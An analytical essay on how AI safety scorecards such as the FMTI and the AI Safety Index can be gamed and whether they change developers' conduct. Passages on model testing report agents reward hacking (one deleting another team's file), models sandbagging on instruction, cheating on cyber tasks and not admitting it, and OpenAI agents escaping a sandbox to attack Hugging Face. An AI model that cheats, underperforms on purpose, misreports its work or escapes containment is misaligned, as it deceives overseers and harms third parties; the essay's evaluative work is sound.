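Unlike conflicting ESG ratings, these two scorecards rarely push a company in opposite directions. Publishing a detailed safety framework should raise a company's grade on both. The main exception is releasing model weights. This earns a point on the FMTI, but the institute's reviewers criticized Meta for it in 2024.

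### Cheap ways to raise a grade

The FMTI team publishes each indicator with notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer. Developers have used this guidance. Wan and colleagues say that some companies set up internal processes for the 2024 edition, and IBM's answers in 2025 closely followed the examples. But IBM still had to provide the facts. Since the FMTI measures only disclosure, a truthful answer written to fit an indicator is a real improvement in disclosure.

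The AI Safety Index is more exposed to ratings management, because a company can publish a document without changing its practices. Anthropic and Meta received higher grades for their safety frameworks after weakening their promises to pause, which shows that a grade can rise while a company's commitments weaken. It doesn't show that either company wrote its framework for the grade, since laws were about to require such documents. The Future of Life Institute is aware of the general problem. Its July 2026 edition concluded that stated commitments were an unreliable guide to practice, and that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation.

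A company raises its FMTI score by writing its own report. Companies that did so in 2025 averaged 29 points more than the others, but they may already have been more open. On the six indicators that a report should barely affect, the gap was 18% of the available points. If those six were typical, greater openness would explain about 18 of the 29 points, and writing the report would explain the other 11. Six indicators are too few for a reliable estimate, but 11 points would be enough to put Meta above Google. A company could gain them through the effort of writing a report, without exaggerating anything.

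Answering the institute's survey is another easy step, and Meta's grade for information sharing rose when it first did so in 2026. The credit for taking part is probably small. If it is worth a tenth of that domain, going from an F to an A on it would add 4.0 × 1/10 × 1/6 ≈ 0.07 to the overall score, less than a third of Meta's rise. The answers may matter more, because they give reviewers evidence in other domains. A company can also choose which questions to answer fully. There is no direct evidence that Meta took part to improve its grade.

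Developers have the most room to mislead raters about facts that only the company knows, such as how it divides computing power among its teams or how it uses unreleased models. Raters can check whether an answer is complete and consistent, but usually not whether it is true. There is no evidence that a developer has taken advantage of this. OpenAI's disclosure about its internal use of new models is slight evidence against the suspicion that developers do, because the company could have kept quiet about a practice that reviewers disliked.

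A high grade still means something even though developers can raise their grades in these ways, but a rise is more convincing when it comes from evidence the company did not write. On the AI Safety Index, most of this evidence is in the current harms domain, where Meta's grade fell.

### Whether the raters are independent

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for AI regulation, so it may benefit when companies look careless. Its staff choose the companies and indicators, and they gather the evidence.

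The case for trusting the grades is that outsiders award them. The institute describes its seven reviewers as an independent panel. They grade against absolute standards rather than on a curve, and they must justify their grades in writing. None of them lists a job at an AI developer. They include the machine-learning researchers Sharon Li and Tegan Maharaj; Robert Trager, who directs a governance institute at Oxford; and Yi Zeng, who leads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The panel can disagree with the institute's staff, and a company can't dismiss the grades as one campaigner's opinion.

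But the institute chooses the panel, and some reviewers are campaigners. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a youth organization that advocates regulation. David Krueger initiated a prominent public statement on AI risk, and the institute's page on the 2026 edition quotes Krueger calling the lack of credible safety plans "scandalous". People who already think the industry is reckless may grade it more harshly than other experts would.

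This kind of bias would probably affect the level of the grades more than their order. The existential safety domain lowers every company's overall score, since none got above a D+ in it. Without it, Anthropic's overall grade would rise from a C+ to a B-, OpenAI's would rise from a C to a C+, and Google DeepMind's would stay at a C, so the three would remain in the same order. The university-led FMTI team also puts them ahead of the other five developers, which is hard to attribute to the institute's campaigning.

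Reviewers may be more candid if their individual grades are confidential, because a company can't identify who failed it. However, an average of 2.0 could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that half gave a B and half a D. The institute could publish the range of grades without naming anyone.

Confidentiality also prevents a proper test for a rater effect like the one among ESG raters. The published averages are only weak evidence, but Meta's grades in different domains moved in opposite directions in 2026, which suggests that reviewers did not simply apply one opinion of the company to every domain.

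Three Chinese companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, received the same three recommendations, word for word. All three lacked a safety framework and a whistleblower policy, so the advice may be right for each, but the identical wording also suggests that the institute treated them partly as a group.

University researchers also have conflicts of interest. When Kevin Klyman left the FMTI team for Google, Rishi Bommasani independently reviewed Klyman's contributions. The FMTI also has an advisory board of outside academics, including the economist Daron Acemoglu, and a non-profit leader, which advises on the index's design. These precautions can't fully remove the concern that someone hoping to work for a developer might grade it leniently.

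Written rules may not remove it either. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organizations that test AI, has published independence standards for evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standards' employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Evaluators may also fear losing access to a company's models if they publish a harsh report. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to allowing outside evaluations will create meaningful oversight. A rater that uses public documents, or tests models that anyone can buy, has less reason to fear that an offended developer will cut off its access.

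### Whether tests of models are harder to game

People who test a model don't have to take its developer's word for how it behaves. On 1 December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that tests models on 17 benchmarks. It covers 78 models, though not every model has been tested on every benchmark. Some benchmarks measure how well safeguards hold up against people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. Others measure how AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, behave while working for users.

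The most widely reported benchmark measures reward hacking, which means fooling the scoring system or breaking the rules instead of doing the task properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was using. The benchmark has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan runs each version of a scenario five times. Such small offences matter because the same habit could do more damage when the stakes are higher, which is the point of Cawley's (2026) headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

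| Developer | Share of runs in which the model cheated | AI Safety Index grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | C |
| Anthropic | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5), 14.1% (Claude Opus 5) | C+ |
| Google | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | C |
| xAI | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | F |

The rank correlation between developers' best results in the table and the AI Safety Index is 0.8. The correlation falls to 0.6 if Gemini 3.8 Flash represents Google instead, so a company's result can depend heavily on which of its models a rater tests. The estimates are also imprecise, with a confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 that runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

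Other tests of behaviour also favour Anthropic and OpenAI. In July 2026, the non-profit FAR.AI tested four models to see how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports consistently low risk for the Claude and GPT families. In late 2025, CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* ranked Claude Opus 4.5 first for safety; Gemini 3 Pro was further behind, though it led in capabilities. An Anthropic model came first in *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) with 4.66 out of 5, against 2.92 for the lowest scorers.

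Google's results are more mixed. It ranks second among the eight developers on the FMTI and third on the AI Safety Index, and its models did worse than OpenAI's and Anthropic's on cheating. But Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Anyone who combines such results into one grade has to decide how much each kind of failure matters, as ESG raters do.

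A developer can't improve these results by publishing a policy. Gray Swan also keeps its questions private so that they don't end up in training data, which makes the tests harder to prepare for. It collects new attacks through public competitions in which people try to break models without knowing which one they are attacking. Artificial Analysis has less protection because four of the five evaluations in its safety index are public, so a developer could train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. Wan and colleagues found that no developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

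Private questions do not rule out every form of gaming. A developer could train a model on similar tasks. This would be a real improvement if the model then cheated less everywhere, but not if it only learned to recognize when it was being tested. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute found that some models could deliberately underperform when told to, though the institute had not yet seen them do so unprompted. This is evidence that some models can mislead testers, not that a developer has used this ability to improve a rating.

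Low cheating rates can also give too favourable an impression. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the same institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, that all five cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked. This does not contradict Gray Swan's results, because the institute tested earlier models on different tasks, and even a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs will cheat sometimes.

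Gray Swan found that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would have about an even chance of at least one success after 50 attempts on the first model (1 − 0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.51) and 12 on the second. Real attempts are not independent, but a low success rate per attempt still offers limited protection when attackers can keep trying.

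Gray Swan pays for its public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. A customer might learn from these what kinds of task to expect in the public tests, though there is no evidence that any customer has used this to improve its public results. Gray Swan is also working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks. It has not obviously favored Nvidia, whose Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest model to break in Gray Swan's November competition.

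Tests of models leave out most of what the AI Safety Index is meant to assess about companies. They can't show whether a developer would delay a profitable release, how it treats whistleblowers or what it lobbies for. A public tracker also can't test models that a company uses only internally.

An incident in July 2026 shows the difference. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI agents escaped from a supposedly offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later. The low cheating rate of a newer OpenAI model suggests that OpenAI's agents may be less inclined to do this again, but it doesn't measure whether the company now contains them better or how quickly it would disclose another escape.

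## What else could explain changes at AI developers, and how to tell

An AI developer may improve after a poor grade for reasons other than the grade. Since 2023, the EU and three American states have passed laws on advanced AI, competition has intensified, and several serious incidents have drawn officials' attention.

The effects of scorecards and laws are also hard to separate. The 2023 FMTI influenced the EU's transparency rules, so a study that attributes every change those rules require to the rules alone will miss part of the index's effect.

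### What the law now requires

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. All developers must document their models for authorities or for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. During the first year, its AI Office instead held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, as the Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026).

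Most of the relevant developers, including Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to comply with the EU AI Act. Meta refused, though it still has to obey the Act itself. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* quotes Meta's Joel Kaplan as saying that the code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

California's law, SB 53, is more likely to have affected the scorecards so far, because it requires more public disclosure. Section 22757.12 of the *California Business and Professions Code* requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each new model, it must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. The law defines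 a large developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, has annual revenue above $500 million.

New York's law originally went further, requiring annual independent audits and banning any release that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended version of March 2026 dropped both, along with special protection for whistleblowers, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says the audit requirement was removed after negotiations that industry heavily influenced. Illinois then became the first state to require audits, in a law that its governor signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin a year after the rest of the law takes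 effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | In force | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 3% of global annual turnover |
| California | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
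| Illinois | 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The latest AI Safety Index used evidence up to 3 June 2026. Of the four jurisdictions, only California could impose penalties by then. But companies often prepare for a law before it takes effect, so laws in the other three could still have influenced the grades.

California's law may even have encouraged companies to weaken their promises to pause. Section 22757.15 of the same code (2025) allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer breaks its own framework, so a company that is unsure whether it would keep a strict promise has a reason to soften it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all updated their frameworks between the last two editions of the index, as the law was coming into force. But OpenAI's clause about competitors dates from April 2025,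 five months before California enacted the law, and a $1 million fine is small for any of these companies.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would override state AI laws for three years. If such a bill passed and companies kept publishing the same information, that would suggest that the state laws were not their only reason for publishing it.

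### Which came first

The first safety frameworks preceded both the AI Safety Index and these state laws. When the index's first edition came out in December 2024, three of the six companies in it had already published a framework. New York's amended law, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, acknowledges that the major developers had already voluntarily made frameworks an industry practice. The state then made them compulsory for large developers.

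Three later disclosures are harder to explain:

| Disclosure | Earlier events that could explain it | Later events that could not, except by anticipation |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's final safety framework, 20 August 2025 | Pledge in Seoul, 2024. Advice from the index, 17 July 2025. EU duties, 2 August 2025 | California enacts its law, 29 September 2025 |
| Anthropic's whistleblower policy, published by June 2026 | OpenAI publishes its own. Advice from the index, July 2025. California enacts its law | Illinois enacts its law, July 2026 |
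| Eight developers' accounts of how they protect model weights, in the December 2025 FMTI | Pledges to the Biden administration. The FMTI's questions. California enacts its law | California's law takes effect, 1 January 2026 |

xAI published its framework 34 days after the institute advised it to improve its draft and 18 days after the EU's duties began. Both fit the timing. xAI's pledge in Seoul explains why a draft existed but not why the company finished it that August.

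The case that the index had an effect is stronger for Anthropic's whistleblower policy, because the institute had specifically asked the company to publish it. California's law requires a large developer to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally, according to the bill summary in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but a company can do that without publishing its policy. Still, once Anthropic had to make sure its procedures met the new law, publishing them would have taken little extra work, so the law may have made the institute's advice easier to follow.

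The third case includes evidence about motives, because Wan and colleagues say some developers described their protections because of the FMTI. The researchers have an interest in finding such effects, but they also dealt directly with the companies. California now requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased model weights, so a further rise in the next FMTI would be weaker evidence of the index's influence.

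Politicians can also apply pressure without passing a new law. In 2025, Google was late publishing its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) says the delay led British lawmakers to question whether Google had kept its public commitments. California's law now requires large developers to publish a report by the time they release a model. If Google publishes its reports more promptly in future, the law will be a more obvious explanation than Google's FMTI score.

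Incidents can force disclosure much faster than an annual scorecard. OpenAI confirmed its agents' attack on Hugging Face within days of the news and notified the EU under the AI Act, according to Euractiv. The Commission first used its new powers a few weeks after this and other security incidents, demanding information about safety, cybersecurity and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The first formal requests date from 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Companies may change their practices because of these exchanges without the public seeing what they told the Commission.

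A company's own explanation would help, but managers have little reason to admit that they acted because of a bad grade. California's requirement to justify changes to a framework should at least produce more dated explanations. Researchers could check these for references to a law, a competitor or a rater's criticism.

### Customers, staff and investors

Pressure from business customers is a plausible cause of disclosure, since some developers told the FMTI team that customers had been asking for the same information. The four companies that Wan and colleagues classify as business-focused averaged 68 points in 2025, compared with 41 for all 13 companies. But Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39. To separate customer pressure from the FMTI's influence, researchers could look at similar suppliers that the index has never scored. If those suppliers began publishing as much over the same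 period, customer pressure would be a better explanation than the index.

Employees who already want a whistleblower policy can also use a scorecard to argue for one, by pointing out that an outside panel marked the company down for not publishing one. This may be what Max Tegmark means when he says that the institute's survey affects internal discussions. But OpenAI published its own policy after critical press reports, so a dispute about how a company treats its staff can lead to disclosure without a rater. Evidence that grades affected resignations or the share of job offers accepted would strengthen the case that scorecards influence companies through their staff.

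Investors can put pressure on a developer more directly once they can trade its shares. Anthropic has been publicly traded since November 2026, and American securities law requires listed companies to tell investors about material risks. If Anthropic discloses more next year, the listing will be one possible reason. But a listing does not guarantee openness, judging by the companies that listed earlier. IBM, Google, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba averaged 46 points on the 2025 FMTI, while the eight developers that were then private averaged 37. Without IBM, the listed companies averaged only 34.

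Investors may also care more about growth than about safety grades. Funds that follow ESG ratings have sold shares in companies after MSCI downgraded them, but no comparable group of funds is known to follow the AI scorecards. Until one does, a low grade will affect a developer's share price only if investors see it as a sign of future lawsuits, lost customers or stricter regulation.

### Whether ratings need regulation behind them

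Poor ratings from KLD had a detectable effect only in highly regulated industries. If AI scorecards work the same way, they should gain influence as disclosure laws take effect.

Mistral seems to be evidence against this. It is based in the EU, which regulates AI more heavily than the United States does, yet it came last in the July 2026 AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute calls this "European dissonance". An EU headquarters and ten months of legal duties were not enough to earn Mistral a passing grade.

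Mistral's F doesn't show that ratings fail where regulation is strong. The index was grading Mistral for the first time, so the company had not had a chance to respond to a grade. The EU also had no power to fine it when the institute stopped collecting evidence. A developer can meet many of its EU duties by giving documents to officials or business customers, which would not help its grade unless the institute saw them. Mistral also did not answer the institute's survey, according to Axios, so its F may partly reflect missing answers rather than poor practice.

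The AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU, which is why the Commission can question OpenAI and Anthropic. Being based in Paris therefore does not by itself make Mistral more regulated than its American competitors.

California's law took effect between the last two editions of the index and probably covers the five American companies in both, so comparing them with the three Chinese companies gives a rough check on its effect. Scores fell by an average of 0.08 points for the American companies and 0.30 for the Chinese ones. The difference of 0.22 points is consistent with the law having helped, but with eight companies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.68, so the law could have made no difference. Chinese developers also face binding rules at home, so the comparison isn't between regulated and unregulated companies.

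This comparison has a more basic weakness, which is that the institute graded all eight companies. Even a clear difference would not show whether the law made the grades more effective or changed companies without them. To find out, researchers would need rated and unrated companies both inside and outside the law's reach. In this invented example, each figure is the average improvement on some measure of conduct:

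| | Rated | Unrated | Effect of the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the law | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Not covered | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The rating adds seven points where the law applies and one point where it doesn't, so regulation strengthens the rating's effect by six points. If only the law mattered, both figures in the last column would be close to zero.

### A test that could separate the causes

Such a study needs a group of developers that receive ratings for the first time and a similar group that does not. For the FMTI's 2025 edition, the team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. The other ten may not be a similar group, because some of them had declined to take part, and companies that decline are probably more secretive to begin with.

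A rater could avoid the problem by choosing at random which developers to rate first. For example, it could identify 40 developers, rate a random 20 this year, and rate the others next year. It would use public evidence, so no company could escape a grade by refusing to cooperate. Companies in both groups would face the same laws and competitors, so if the rated group then improved more, the rating would be the most likely explanation.

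If a rater won't draw lots, researchers could instead compare graded companies with similar ungraded ones. Amazon and Microsoft, for example, have never appeared in the AI Safety Index, although they compete with companies that have. Researchers should match companies on size, customers, whether they release their model weights and which laws apply to them. The comparison could still be biased if the institute chose to grade companies whose safety practices were already attracting attention.

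The researchers should choose their indicators before the first rating and keep them unchanged until the study ends. They should also measure every company before announcing which ones they will rate, because some companies may begin to improve as soon as they expect a grade. The researchers could collect the same evidence on the unrated companies from public documents and keep those results private until the study ends.

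Some of the indicators should not count towards the published grade. For example, the grade could reward a company for having a policy on outside testing, while the researchers privately record whether outside testers finish before each release. If only the policies improve, companies are probably managing their ratings. If testers also start finishing before releases, companies have changed conduct that the grade doesn't reward.

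To measure conduct, the study should use sources that neither the rater nor the company controls. These could include outside tests of models and public lobbying records, though the tests don't measure how a company behaves. The institute had advised OpenAI to stop lobbying against state safety laws, and according to NYU Stern's account of the Illinois bill, OpenAI and Anthropic did not join the technology lobby in opposing it. Raters hope for this kind of change, but a company that already publishes a framework may have its own reasons to accept a law that requires competitors to publish one.

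Official sources will improve from 2028, when Illinois will require independent auditors to check whether large developers follow the law and New York will begin publishing an annual report on critical safety incidents. But New York's report will combine and anonymize the incidents, so researchers won't be able to use it to compare rated companies with unrated ones. California's disclosures are available sooner. Companies write these themselves, but California law prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the disclosures are more like the toxic-release figures than answers to a voluntary survey.

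### Why nine to thirteen companies are too few

AI developers' scores change a great deal for reasons unrelated to ratings. Among the nine developers that the FMTI scored in both 2024 and 2025, the standard deviation of the changes was 20.7 points.

If researchers compare n₁ rated companies with n₂ unrated ones, the smallest effect they have an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% level is roughly:

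2.8 × s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here s is the standard deviation of the changes. With s = 20.7, this gives:

| Rated companies | Unrated companies | Smallest effect the study would usually detect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 39 points |
| 7 | 6 | 32 points |
| 20 | 20 | 18 points |
| 67 | 67 | 10 points |

The new information that developers released for the 2024 FMTI raised their scores by 14.2 points on average. If a rating had an effect of that size, a study of 13 companies would detect it only about one time in five, so finding no effect would be only weak evidence that the rating had none.

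A positive result from such a small study would also be misleading. With 13 companies, the difference between the groups would have to reach about 25 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 14 points, every significant estimate in the right direction would exaggerate it by more than three-quarters.

Developers also resemble one another, so they provide less independent evidence. In 2025, Anthropic earned a point on 33 of the 35 indicators on which OpenAI did. If both companies began publishing the same kind of document next year, one might have copied the other.

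Better measurement could make an effect easier to detect, as much as adding more companies would. Part of the 20.7-point standard deviation comes from changes in the FMTI's questions and methods. If fixed indicators halved it, a study of 13 companies could detect an effect of about 16 points instead of 32. Otherwise, detecting an effect that small would take four times as many companies.

Researchers could also study several models from each developer, but this adds less information than the number of models suggests. The same managers and policies shape all of a company's models, so their results tend to be similar. Five models from each of 13 companies make 65 observations. If the correlation between results from the same company is 0.6, those observations provide about as much information as 65 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) ≈ 19 independent ones.

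Data on several models would be more useful for comparisons within a company. If a developer improves the documentation of its flagship after a poor FMTI score but not that of its other models, the index is a likely cause, because most laws and customer demands would not apply only to the flagship. Flagships generally attract more attention, so researchers would need to check that the gap in documentation wasn't already growing before the score.

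Differences in when companies were first graded can also help separate the effect of ratings from other causes. The AI Safety Index first graded DeepSeek in July 2025, Alibaba in December 2025 and Mistral in July 2026. A law that takes effect on one date can't easily explain improvements that begin at each company shortly after its own first grade. Researchers could use archived documents to score all three before and after those dates, comparing each newly graded company only with those not yet graded. Three companies would not settle the question, but each developer added to a scorecard would provide another test, as long as somebody records its practices beforehand.
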